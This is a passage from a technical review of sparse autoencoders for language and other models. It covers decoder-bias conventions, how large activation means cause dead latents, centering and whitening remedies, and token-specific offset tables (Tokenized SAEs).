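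*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders, covering every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 language models. During training, the encoder subtracts the decoder bias, b_dec, from its input, and both the encoder and decoder biases start at zero. The subtraction therefore doesn't change the encoder's output at the first step, and any effect comes from later updates.

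After training, they fold the subtraction into the encoder. They also undo a rescaling, because in training they had divided all activations by a constant C. The published parameters are

b′_enc = C b_enc − C W_enc b_dec

b′_dec = C b_dec

θ′ = Cθ,

with W_enc and W_dec unchanged. The code entries become C times as large, which puts them on the scale of the original activations.

The published versions of these autoencoders encode raw activations without subtracting anything first. Their encoder bias b′_enc combines the encoder bias learned in training with the correction for the origin, while the firing threshold θ′ is a separate parameter. To find out which latents would fire at the origin, a user has to compute b′_enc + W_enc b′_dec, which equals C b_enc, and compare each entry with θ′, rather than check only the sign of b′_enc.

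Lieberum and colleagues made one exception, for the transcoders in their collection, which read the input of an MLP layer and predict its output. They stopped subtracting b_dec from the input, because a transcoder's input and output are in different spaces, but still added it at the output.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced *Gemma Scope 2*, the newer collection for Gemma 3, on 19 December 2025. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) again subtract b_dec during training, start both biases at zero, and fold the subtraction into the encoder bias afterwards. For the chat models, they fine-tune the base models' autoencoders on conversations, so the decoder bias starts at the origin learned from a different model and different text.

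Outside the laboratories, researchers have copied these conventions. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, lists the geometric-median start among the three methods that helped most, in a post that describes itself as fairly informal. An undated practical guide by Stevens writes the encoder with the subtraction and recommends the OpenAI and Gemma Scope papers as the best references. There is still no single standard:

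| Set-up | Encoder input | Start of decoder bias | Start of encoder bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2023 | x − b_d | geometric median | library default |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | x | zero | zero |
| OpenAI top-k, June 2024 | x − b_pre | geometric median | none in the published equation |
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | x − b_dec, folded later | zero | zero |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | x | zero | chosen for a target firing rate |
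| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | x − b_dec, folded later | zero | zero |

### Where the decoder bias ends up

At a minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to every parameter is zero. Suppose first that the encoder doesn't subtract b_d. The sparsity penalty then doesn't depend on b_d, and the derivative of the average of ‖x − W_d f − b_d‖² is −2 times the average reconstruction error. The average error must therefore be zero, which gives

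b_d = mean(x) − W_d mean(f).

This is the same equation that the offset satisfies in affine NMF. It means that the decoder bias supplies whatever part of the average activation the latents don't.

With the subtraction, b_d also affects the loss through the encoder. Let ḡ be the average over the data of the derivatives g_i, written as a vector. The full derivative with respect to b_d is

−2 mean(x − x̂) − W_eᵀḡ.

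But the derivative with respect to b_e is ḡ, which is also zero at a minimum. The second term therefore vanishes, and the equation for b_d is the same as before. OpenAI's published top-k equation has no b_e, so ḡ need not be zero. The bias then takes the value at which the two terms cancel, and the average reconstruction error can differ from zero.

Real training stops close to such a point but not exactly at it, and anyone with the activations can check how close by computing the average error over the data, a vector r. Adding r to the output bias alone, without changing the codes, lowers the mean squared error by ‖r‖².

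The learned origin equals the mean of the data only when W_d mean(f) = 0. If the directions are linearly independent, this requires every latent to be zero on every input, as in the earlier proof about the mean. The directions of an overcomplete dictionary can cancel out, but the equation doesn't require them to, so the "centering term" generally doesn't centre the data.

Rival origins can also satisfy the same equation. In the two-feature example, the mean of the data is (4.86, 1.08). With the original features, the average code is (1.8, 0.1), so the latents contribute (1.86, 0.08) on average, which leaves (3, 1) for the bias. With the English feature flipped, the average code is (0.2, 0.1) and the latents contribute (−0.14, 0.08), which leaves (5, 1). The check can therefore show that a bias has not finished training, but it can't show that a zero in the code means the feature is absent.

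To score an autoencoder, Gao and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues both divide its squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation. An autoencoder with every latent switched off predicts b_d instead, which gives a larger average squared error whenever b_d differs from the mean. In the example, the average squared error is 0.45 when predicting the mean and 3.92 when predicting (3, 1), almost nine times as much. Switching off all the latents is therefore a harsher intervention than replacing each activation with the mean.

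The choice of penalty affects the result as well. An L1 penalty makes the code entries too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with a single feature of size 1, which an autoencoder with λ = 1 reconstructs as ½. In general, the error is λ/2 whenever the feature is present. If the feature is present on a fraction p of the data, the average error can be zero only if b_d moves along the feature's direction by

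e = pλ / (2(1 − p)),

so that the reconstruction is slightly too high on the remaining data. With λ = 0.1, a feature present on 90% of the data moves the bias by 0.45, which is the shift from 3 to 3.45 found earlier for the English feature. A feature present on 1% moves it by only 0.0005. Many rare features with similar directions could still add up to a noticeable displacement. Training that limits the number of active latents, as in top-k and Gemma Scope autoencoders, puts no direct pressure on the size of the codes and so avoids this particular shift.

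### The linear case

An autoencoder without a ReLU is different. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, study one whose code is W_e x + b_e and whose output is W_d f + b_d. They prove that for any fixed weights, the reconstruction error is lowest when

b_d = mean(x) and b_e = −W_e mean(x).

Bourlard and Kamp gave a simpler version of the proof in 1988. By the folding argument, these are the biases of an encoder that subtracts the mean from its input, so a linear autoencoder can learn mean-centering by itself.

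The equation for b_d holds here too, but linear codes can be negative, so their average can be zero even when the latents are in constant use. If mean(f) = 0, the equation reduces to b_d = mean(x).

However, the mean is only one of many optimal origins for a linear autoencoder, because the shift identity lets us add any vector t to b_e and subtract W_d t from b_d. In the two-feature example, an exact linear autoencoder with two latents could have its origin at any point of the plane. A ReLU excludes the origins that would need negative codes, and the sparsity penalty ranks the rest. With two latents, the mean is one of the excluded origins, so if b_d started there, training would have to move it away to reach an exact nonnegative code.

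## Large activation means and latents that never fire

Starting the decoder bias at zero, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done, can leave many latents dead, meaning they never fire. If every activation contains the same large vector, that vector can keep many latents' inputs negative on all the data. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders with identical settings on models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. Rates also varied within a single model, from over 80% in early layers of ESM3, a protein language model, to under 20% in later ones. Simon and colleagues attribute most of this variation to the mean activation, and recommend starting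 the decoder bias at the centre of the data.

### How many latents start dead

A latent's pre-activation is the number its encoder computes before the ReLU. When training starts with all biases at zero, a latent with encoder weights w has the pre-activation

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the data. The term w·μ is the same for every input, and only w·(x − μ) depends on what the input contains. Suppose that one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gets a constant +10 and fires on everything. With a weight of −0.01 it gets −10 and never fires.

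Simon and colleagues measure the relative size of the constant term by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. In the two-feature example, the mean (4.86, 1.08) has length 4.98 and σ has length 0.67, so γ is about 7.4.

The share of dead latents follows from γ. Each latent's encoder weights start as a random vector of length one in d dimensions, and the dot product of such a vector with any fixed vector is approximately normal. Across latents, w·μ therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. For a typical latent, w·(x − μ) has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d across inputs. Among N independent normal values, we expect one to lie more than C standard deviations above the mean, where

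C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. If w·μ is below −C‖σ‖/√d, we expect no input to make the latent fire. The share of latents with so low a constant term is

Φ(−C/γ).

The number of dimensions cancels, so the formula applies equally to small and large models. The number of inputs matters little, since C rises only from 3.72 for 10,000 inputs to 4.75 for a million.

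In a top-k autoencoder, a latent must also rank among the k largest on at least one input. When γ is large, the same k latents win on almost every input, namely those with the largest constant terms. With n latents, the winners are those whose constant term is at least t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero. Any other latent needs an input that lifts it over this bar, so the share that never fires is

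Φ(t_k − C/γ).

This share includes the latents that are negative on every input. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42, which gives:

| γ | Negative on every input | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The 3% figure for γ = 1 is too low because the formula ignores how much the varying term raises the threshold. Setting the threshold from the full spread of the pre-activations, √(‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²)/√d, gives a share of about 20%. At γ = 8, the same correction makes almost no difference.

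### Tests at initialization

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data for which they could set γ. Each vector had 50 coordinates and was the sum of five out of 100 random directions, plus a large constant in one coordinate. The share of dead latents rose with every increase in γ. The share of latents that were negative on every input followed Φ(−C/γ) closely, and the top-k formula was accurate for γ above 3. When they kept the mean fixed and changed the standard deviation, the results fell on the same curves. Because these experiments changed only the mean or the standard deviation, they are good evidence that a large mean causes latents to start dead.

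For real activations, the evidence is a correlation across 454 layers of 19 models. The rank correlation between γ and the share of latents that were always negative was 0.82, where 1 means both put the layers in the same order. For the top-k route, it was 0.89. Layers of the same model aren't independent data points, but γ also predicted death rates within model families. Only 87 of the layers come from language models, and none of those language models has more than about 410 million parameters.

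Before computing γ, Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm to give all activation vectors the same length. Multiplying one vector by 10 multiplies all of its pre-activations by 10 and doesn't change which latents fire at initialization. But vectors of very different lengths inflate σ and make γ look too small. Without this step, γ correlates with the death rate in the wrong direction in the vision model DINOv3-7B, at −0.61.

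The formulas also assume that w·(x − μ) is normally distributed. In layer 29 of ESM3, its largest value over 100,000 inputs is typically 8 standard deviations, rather than the 4.3 expected under a normal distribution, so rare inputs activate some latents that the formulas predict are dead. For AlphaFold3, with γ near 15, the top-k formula predicts that 98% of latents are dead, which matches the measured share. For the middle layer of ESM3, with γ near 8, it predicts 97%, while the paper reports that 83% of ESM3's latents are dead at initialization. Setting C to 8 lowers the prediction only to 92%, so rare large values may not fully explain the gap.

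### How a dead latent can revive

A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder weights and encoder bias receive no gradient. The decoder bias b_d does receive one, because it is part of every reconstruction. If the encoder subtracts b_d from its input, the pre-activation is

w·(x − b_d) + b_e = w·(μ − b_d) + w·(x − μ) + b_e.

As b_d approaches μ, the constant term shrinks for all latents, whether or not they fire. The relevant ratio during training is therefore ‖μ − b_d‖/‖σ‖, which equals γ when b_d is zero.

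Without the subtraction, b_d doesn't appear in the pre-activation, so it can't revive dead latents. In a set-up like Anthropic's of April 2024, a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input would stay dead unless something else prevented it, such as a penalty on dead latents or encoder biases chosen for a target firing rate. The subtraction can therefore affect which latents still fire after training.

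Simon and colleagues tested this by training on artificial data with γ = 20, once normally and once with b_d frozen at its starting value. With b_d frozen, the latents that had started negative on every input stayed dead for all two million steps. With normal training they revived slowly, and some were still dead at the end. Latents that had only lost the top-k competition revived within about 200,000 steps in both cases. They don't need b_d to change, because the winning latents become less active during training, which lowers the activation needed to enter the top k.

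This also kills some latents, because as the active latents become less active, some drop below zero and stay there. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled half of the top-k revivals, and at γ = 30 they cancelled nearly all of them. In layer 37 of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents dead by top-k fell by 79 percentage points, while the share that was negative on every input rose by 76.

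AuxK, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use against dead latents, prevented most of the new deaths up to γ = 20. But it applies a ReLU to the dead latents first, so a latent that is always negative gets no gradient from it. AuxK also didn't make b_d learn the mean any faster.

### Why active latents capture the mean before the bias

For γ up to 5, the bias covered about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it covered about 90% after two million steps, which reduces the effective γ from 20 to 2. At that value, the first formula gives 2% as the share of latents that are negative on every input, compared with 42% at the start. For γ of 30 or more, the bias covered only 50–70% of the mean, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

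The active latents learn the mean much sooner than the bias does because their weights multiply the input. If a coordinate is near 1,000, changing an encoder weight on it by 0.001 changes the pre-activation by 1, while the same change to the bias moves the reconstruction by only 0.001. The gradients also differ, and at initialization the ratio of the gradient for encoder weights on the large coordinate to the gradient for the encoder bias grew in proportion to ‖μ‖. To check whether the optimizer was responsible, Simon and colleagues used one that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. The latents still captured the mean within a few thousand steps, whatever its length. After a million steps, the bias had captured about 60% of a mean of length 10 and almost none of a mean of length 200.

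Once the latents reconstruct the mean, the remaining error is small and no longer pushes the bias in a consistent direction. At γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when all the weights were frozen, but only 87% in a million steps when the latents were also trained. This is consistent with the stationary condition for the decoder bias, which determines only the sum of the bias and the latents' average contribution. Training still favors moving the mean into the bias, because this frees one of the k places, but the effect is slow.

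The time to recover therefore depends on the length of the mean, not only on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and about 98% of their latents started dead. But AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, compared with 500 for the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of AlphaFold3's latents were still dead, compared with 83% of the ESM3 layer's. At the highest learning rate in these experiments, 0.001, one coordinate of the bias can move about 100 units in 100,000 steps if each step is about as large as the learning rate, as with Adam. In the three real models where Simon and colleagues followed the bias for that long, it had captured less than 0.3% of the mean.

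### Starting the bias at the centre of the data

If b_d starts at μ, the constant term is zero for every latent from the first step. This reduced the share of dead latents at initialization from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without an auxiliary loss. The difference persisted through training. In the middle layer of ESM3, the share stayed near zero with centering, but ended at about 75% without centering and about 25% with AuxK.

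On the artificial data with γ = 40, centering reduced the reconstruction error by a factor of ten. Simon and colleagues also measured how well the learned directions matched the true ones. They took each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction, where 1 is a perfect match, and averaged these values. The average was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. In 50 dimensions, a dictionary of 100 random directions (their default size) would score about 0.35, so without centering the autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the true directions.

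For ESM3 they counted how many of 187 known protein concepts, such as annotated kinds of site or region, at least one latent could identify well:

| Latents | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

With centering, 2,048 latents captured more concepts than 8,192 did without it. The larger dictionary may have had fewer live latents than the smaller one, since only about 1,400 were alive in a separate run with 8,192 latents, a larger k and no centering.

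Latents that fire aren't necessarily useful, however. Rescaling each activation with LayerNorm lowered the share of dead latents on ESM3 to about 20%, but the autoencoder captured fewer concepts than one with no preprocessing. The concept counts are therefore stronger evidence for centering than the share of dead latents.

Centering also helped ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. On the vision model DINOv2-L, it reduced a JumpReLU autoencoder's dead latents from 63% to none at a comparable sparsity. On AlphaFold3, a JumpReLU autoencoder with centering had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents fired on each input, ten times the target. Centering also does not prevent training itself from killing latents. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a centered ReLU autoencoder started with almost no dead latents, but a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of them.

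### Where the arithmetic mean fails

The arithmetic mean and the geometric median nearly coincide in 15 of the 19 models, so it makes little difference which one the bias starts at. In the other four, a few tokens with enormous activations pull the mean away from the rest. For example, if 99 values are near 1 and one is 1,000, their mean is about 11. Subtracting it moves the 99 ordinary values to about −10, so centering adds a constant offset instead of removing one.

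Simon and colleagues measured the share of dead latents at initialization in the worst-affected layer of each of these models. DINOv3 processes images and ModernBERT processes text:

| Model and layer | No centering | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
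| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four layers, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing. The default is therefore the geometric median, estimated from only 500 tokens. This result gives a reason to start from the geometric median, as Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had already done. The median works better here because it is close to most of the tokens, but that closeness is little evidence of where any feature is absent.

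### A good start and the true offset

The artificial data allow a check on this because Simon and colleagues chose the offset. Each vector is the offset plus five of the 100 directions, whose strengths are at least 0.5 and average 1.3. Each direction is present in 5% of the data, so its average code entry is 0.065. These averages are all positive, so the mean of the data isn't the true offset. For random directions, the mean is about 0.65 from the true offset, or half the strength of a typical active feature.

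At γ = 40, however, the mean and the true offset are both about 125 units from zero, where the uncentered bias starts. The length of σ is about 3.1, so a bias that started at the true offset would leave a ratio of only 0.2, for which the formulas predict almost no dead latents. The experiment compares a start close to both points with one far from both, so it shows that the distant start is bad but not which of the two points is the better origin.

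The other measurements don't settle this either. The cosine scores compare only directions, not offsets. The bias curves track how much of the mean is captured by b_d, but the true offset differs from the mean by only about 4% of its length at γ = 5 and 0.5% at γ = 40, so the two are hard to tell apart. The bias can also keep moving after a centered start, so its starting point needn't be the learned origin.

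Common features would separate the mean from the true offset. Suppose that the data contain n perpendicular features of size 1, each independently present on a fraction p of the inputs. Measured from the point where all the features are absent, the mean has length p√n and σ has length √(np(1 − p)). A bias that starts at this point therefore leaves a ratio of

√(p / (1 − p)).

This ratio is 0.23 for features present on 5% of the data, but 3 for features present on 90%. In the two-feature example, where English text makes up 90% of the data, the ratio is 2.8 when starting at the true offset of (3, 1), 0.24 when starting at the geometric median of (5, 1), and zero when starting at the mean. For a high-dimensional dataset with a ratio of 2.8, the top-k formula predicts that 81% of latents would start dead. Choosing the starting offset by counting dead latents would therefore lead to rejecting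 the true offset of such data. An experiment on this question would need both common and rare features, and would have to compare the final bias with the known offset.

### Activations that vary in few directions

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon and colleagues found that subtracting the average activation did not eliminate dead latents in the middle layer of Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. Centering lowered the share of dead latents at initialization only from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. This is an exception to their statement in the conference's lay summary that subtracting the average "eliminates death across every model we tested".

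Evo1's activations have 4,096 coordinates, but 99% of their variance lies along four principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. After centering, no latent has a negative pre-activation on every input, but latents whose weights point along these four directions have much larger pre-activations than the rest, so they are repeatedly among the top k. The formulas don't capture this because they are based on the assumption that w·(x − μ) varies by about the same amount for every latent.

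PCA whitening solves this problem. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data so that the principal components become the coordinates, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has the same variance, and no latents started dead in any of the models. For Evo1, partial whitening was enough to remove the dead latents: raising each component's variance to the power 0.4 instead of making them all equal. Dividing the original coordinates by their standard deviations, without the rotation, left 49% dead.

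Simon and colleagues advise whitening when the effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the variance, is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. This threshold is cautious, since centering alone reduced the share of dead latents to 2.3% or less in three of the eight layers they list below it.

Whitening can change what the autoencoder learns as well as how many latents stay active. If training measures the error on whitened data, an error in a low-variance direction counts as much as one in a high-variance direction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, avoided this by converting the reconstruction back to the original scale before computing the error. They tested whitening on the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For top-k autoencoders, the accuracy of classifiers that read a single latent rose from 0.754 to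 0.809, while the explained variance fell from 0.837 to 0.794. Two tests of how cleanly ablating latents removes a concept showed no significant change. The comparison doesn't include centering without whitening, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy gain came from subtracting the mean.

A less intrusive method changes only the starting weights, not the data. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, have an effective rank of only about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. In a public collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents. Wang and colleagues therefore project the initial weights onto the directions with the most variance. Combined with a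 version of Adam that updates only latents with nonzero gradients, this reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with a million latents. On Evo1, the method worked only when Simon and colleagues kept one or two directions, which puts all 8,192 latents on a line or in a plane at the start.

### Little effect on GPT-2 and Pythia

Centering made little difference to the trained autoencoders for GPT-2 and the small Pythia language models, because they had few dead latents even without it. In the GPT-2 layer that Simon and colleagues list, 33% of latents were dead at random initialization without centering, and none were with it. But training can revive dead latents on its own, and Simon and colleagues could train an autoencoder with no dead latents for every language model in the study.

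This may explain why earlier work on GPT-2 gave the mean little attention, since a model with a small mean can't show the effects of a large one. In their GPT-2 ablations, Gao and colleagues credit the fall in dead latents mostly to AuxK and to initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. They also found that removing the encoder bias slowed training slightly but didn't change the final error, which implies that their autoencoders normally had the encoder bias that the published equation omits.

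No other group appears to have repeated the comparison between centered and uncentered training. Researchers use centering, but often without a control. For example, in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) subtracted the mean activation of an aircraft classifier before training and reported an explained variance of 0.998, with no uncentered autoencoder for comparison.

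Centering does not fix the problem of activations that are extremely large on a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) study this problem in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the closest later work. In the middle layer of GPT-2, these activations put 97% of the variance around the mean along one direction. Delisle and Tan trained top-k autoencoders from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. On GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, a much higher share than in the dictionary as a whole.

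The autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, but each run does so with different latents. A single latent can point along the direction, or several can point partly along it while their other components cancel. The top-k objective does not distinguish between these solutions, but an L1 penalty favors the single latent because latents that point only partly along the direction need larger code entries. Adding a small L1 penalty to the top-k loss on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred between runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Removing the dominant direction before encoding and adding it back to the output also made the top latents more consistent, with 73–99.5% recurring in the affected models.

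GPT-2 can therefore have few dead latents and still have important latents that depend on the random starting point. Subtracting the mean doesn't help, because variation around the mean defines the dominant direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the large activations occur mainly on the first token of each text, and excluding it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. No single offset can fit both that first token and the rest of the text.

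## Separate offsets for each token or kind of input

Two separate offsets can fit the first token of a text and the tokens after it, since anyone running the model knows which token comes first. More generally, the offset can depend on some known fact t about the input:

x ≈ Wh + b(t).

The fact t might be the current token, or whether the input is an image or a sentence. Each value of t has its own origin.

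This also adds freedom. With one offset, the shift identity allows a single vector δ for the whole dataset. Now every value of t can have its own:

Wh + b(t) = W(h − δ(t)) + (b(t) + Wδ(t)).

For a fixed dictionary with independent directions, the L1 penalty again removes this freedom, but the condition is stricter. In the exact fit with the smallest L1 penalty, every code entry is zero on at least one data point for each value of t, not just on one data point overall.

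### A decoder vector for each token

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, use the current token as t. Their autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t),

where W_lookup is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The offset is b(t) = b_dec + W_lookup(t). The encoder is the ordinary one, so a user can compute the code without knowing the token and needs the table only to reconstruct the activation. A top-k version works the same way. Dooms and Wilhelm first presented the method in a 2024 forum post, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, which drew a long discussion.

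Each token's table entry starts from the activation the model produces when the text contains only that token after the special marker that opens every text. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. The table and the encoder each give a rough copy of the input on their own, so Dooms and Wilhelm multiply the table by α and the encoder by 1 − α. Setting α = 0.5 worked well in all their experiments. Training changes a table entry only when its token occurs, which is much less often than a typical latent fires, so they gave the table a learning rate up to 100 times higher.

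They also tracked α during training. It ended between 0.5 and 0.6 in GPT-2 small and between 0.4 and 0.45 in Pythia-1.4B. According to the forum post, the final value depends on the starting value. One run might settle near 0.3 while another rises towards 0.5 and reaches a lower loss.

At a minimum of the training loss, each entry satisfies the equation for a single decoder bias, with averages over the occurrences of its own token only:

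b(t) = mean_t(x) − W_dec mean_t(f).

As with the single bias, runs that divide a token's mean differently between the offset and the latents can all satisfy it.

### Latents that mostly reconstruct tokens

On their project page, Dooms and Wilhelm say the idea came from time spent on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting latents, where the vast majority of latents seemed to depend on the token and not on its context. They give two reasons why training would produce such latents. First, an activation usually resembles the one its token produces alone. In every model and layer they tested, for more than 20% of prompts, the activation was closer to the one the last token produces alone than to the one any other token produces alone. Second, short sequences dominate the training data. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, about 2,000 short sequences occur more than a million times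 as often as an arbitrary one.

They tested this on Bloom's public autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and estimated that 35–45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, 76% of the latents fired on some token given alone. For 39% of them, the token that activated the latent most strongly also predicted where it would fire in longer prompts, and for 66%, at least one of the activating tokens did. These two figures are more informative than the 76%, because a latent that fires on a lone token may still depend on context or may be responding to the token's early position in the text.

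### Results on GPT-2 small and Pythia

Dooms and Wilhelm found that autoencoders with the table needed about 25% fewer active latents for the same reconstruction quality on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They also trained pairs of top-k autoencoders with k = 30 on layers 5 to 11, and the tokenized versions reached the ordinary versions' final scores 6 to 10 times sooner. Some of that speedup must come from the starting values, since the table holds a usable reconstruction of each token before training begins.

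For Pythia-1.4B they used k = 50 and measured how much the language model's loss rises, as a fraction of its normal value, when the reconstruction replaces the activation:

| Layer | Ordinary top-k | With the token table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The advantage shrinks with depth in Pythia, which fits the forum post's own caveat that the token may matter less in deeper layers and larger models. But the advantage did not shrink with depth in GPT-2 small, and the Pythia autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, too few to converge.

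The latents also changed, with fewer than 5% of them firing on any token given alone. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each of several autoencoders, without knowing which autoencoder each came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). With the table, the average score rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for top-k autoencoders and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU autoencoders. They describe these scores as preliminary because the samples are so small. In layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, 10–50% of the latents were dead with the table, from about as many as without it to twice as many.

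### Parameters outside the sparsity count

In the discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, a commenter objected that the count of active latents leaves out the vectors added by the table. For GPT-2 small, the table has 50,257 vectors, while an autoencoder with 12,288 latents has 24,576 encoder and decoder vectors, so the table roughly triples the total. Each reconstruction uses only one table vector, so counting it would raise k from 30 to 31, a small increase compared with a 25% saving. The larger question is whether any autoencoder with that many extra parameters would do as well.

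The developers replied that a tokenized autoencoder with 6,144 latents beats an ordinary one with 49,152. Extra parameters can't explain that result, because the tokenized autoencoder has fewer vectors in total. The two decoders are similar in size, with 56,401 vectors (including the table) and 49,152, but each latent also needs an encoder vector and a table entry doesn't. This brings the totals to 62,545 vectors for the tokenized autoencoder and 98,304 for the ordinary one. Training time might explain at least part of the result, because the ordinary autoencoder was improving slightly faster when training stopped at 130 million tokens.

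The comparison of dictionary sizes also had a bug that left the tables at their starting values. The developers didn't repeat the whole comparison, but they plotted a correctly trained version beside the faulty ones. A similar mistake left a ReLU autoencoder's table untrained in the 2025 paper's main comparison on layer 8. Both errors would make the method look worse, so they don't explain its advantage.

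The commenter proposed a stricter test, comparing a dictionary with about 56,000 ordinary latents and k = 30 to one with about 6,000 latents, the table and k = 29, each trained on 300 million tokens. The developers called this fair, but the 2025 paper doesn't report it. The developers also argued that few researchers can train dictionaries with millions of latents, where using some for tokens would matter less. OpenAI had already trained one with 16 million latents, and a latent for each GPT-2 token would use only 0.3% of them. But a token latent would still take one of the k places whenever it fired.

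### A zero that depends on the token

Take two tokens, "Paris" and "table", that occur equally often, and suppose that 20% of the occurrences of each are in texts about France. The first coordinate of the activation measures how strongly France is present. The second is 1 on "Paris" and 0 on "table". The separate offsets are b(Paris) = (4, 1) and b(table) = (0, 0):

| Token and text | Activation | Code with the single offset (0, 0) and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code with separate offsets and direction (1, 0) |
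|---|---|---|---|
| "table", other text | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "table", text about France | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "Paris", other text | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | 0 |
| "Paris", text about France | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | 1 |

Separate offsets lower the average L1 penalty from 2.7 to 0.2. The four units of France that come with the word "Paris" are now in the offset table instead of the code. An ordinary autoencoder could lower the average penalty to 2.26 by replacing (0, 1) with a direction along (4, 1). That latent would fire at 4.12 on every "Paris" and never on "table", so it would be a token latent of the kind Dooms and Wilhelm found. The offset table supplies the same token-specific contribution without a penalty.

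With separate offsets, a code of 0 on "Paris" corresponds to four units of the France direction, while a code of 1 on "table" corresponds to one. The code is higher on "table" even though the "Paris" activation contains more of the direction, because the code measures only how much the context adds to the token's own contribution. To compare amounts between tokens, a researcher has to add back each token's offset. Ablation also leaves the offset in place, so setting the latent to zero on "Paris" gives (4, 1), which keeps most of the France component.

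Zero means "typical for this token" in this example only because 80% of the occurrences of "Paris" are at (4, 1). If 70% of them were in texts about France, (5, 1) would be the typical activation, but zero would still stand for (4, 1), since the latent can only add to the offset. All tokens share the dictionary, so reversing the latent's direction for "Paris" would also reverse it for "table". Zero would then stand for the typical value for "Paris" but the rarer value for "table", and the average penalty would rise from 0.45 to 0.55.

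The table vectors have a clear meaning. The developers compared activations from 128-token prompts with every table vector in GPT-2, and the closest vector was the last token's in 88–98% of cases, depending on the layer. When they used the activations of tokens on their own instead of the table vectors, the figure was only 35–77%. A commenter raised a caution for anyone tracing how later parts of the model use these vectors. If many tokens have similar vectors, as "The" with and without a leading space do, a later latent may be responding to something the whole group shares.

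### Subtracting the table before encoding

Another suggestion in the discussion was to subtract the table vector from the encoder's input as well, as Anthropic's original design does with its single decoder bias:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec − W_lookup(t)) + b_enc).

If the token's offset isn't subtracted from the encoder's input, the commenter argued, the encoder receives the whole activation but has to produce a code for only part of it. Subtracting a single offset doesn't change which codes are possible, because the encoder bias can absorb it. Subtracting a separate offset for each token does, because it lowers the latents' inputs by W_enc W_lookup(t), which differs between tokens, while the encoder bias is the same for all of them.

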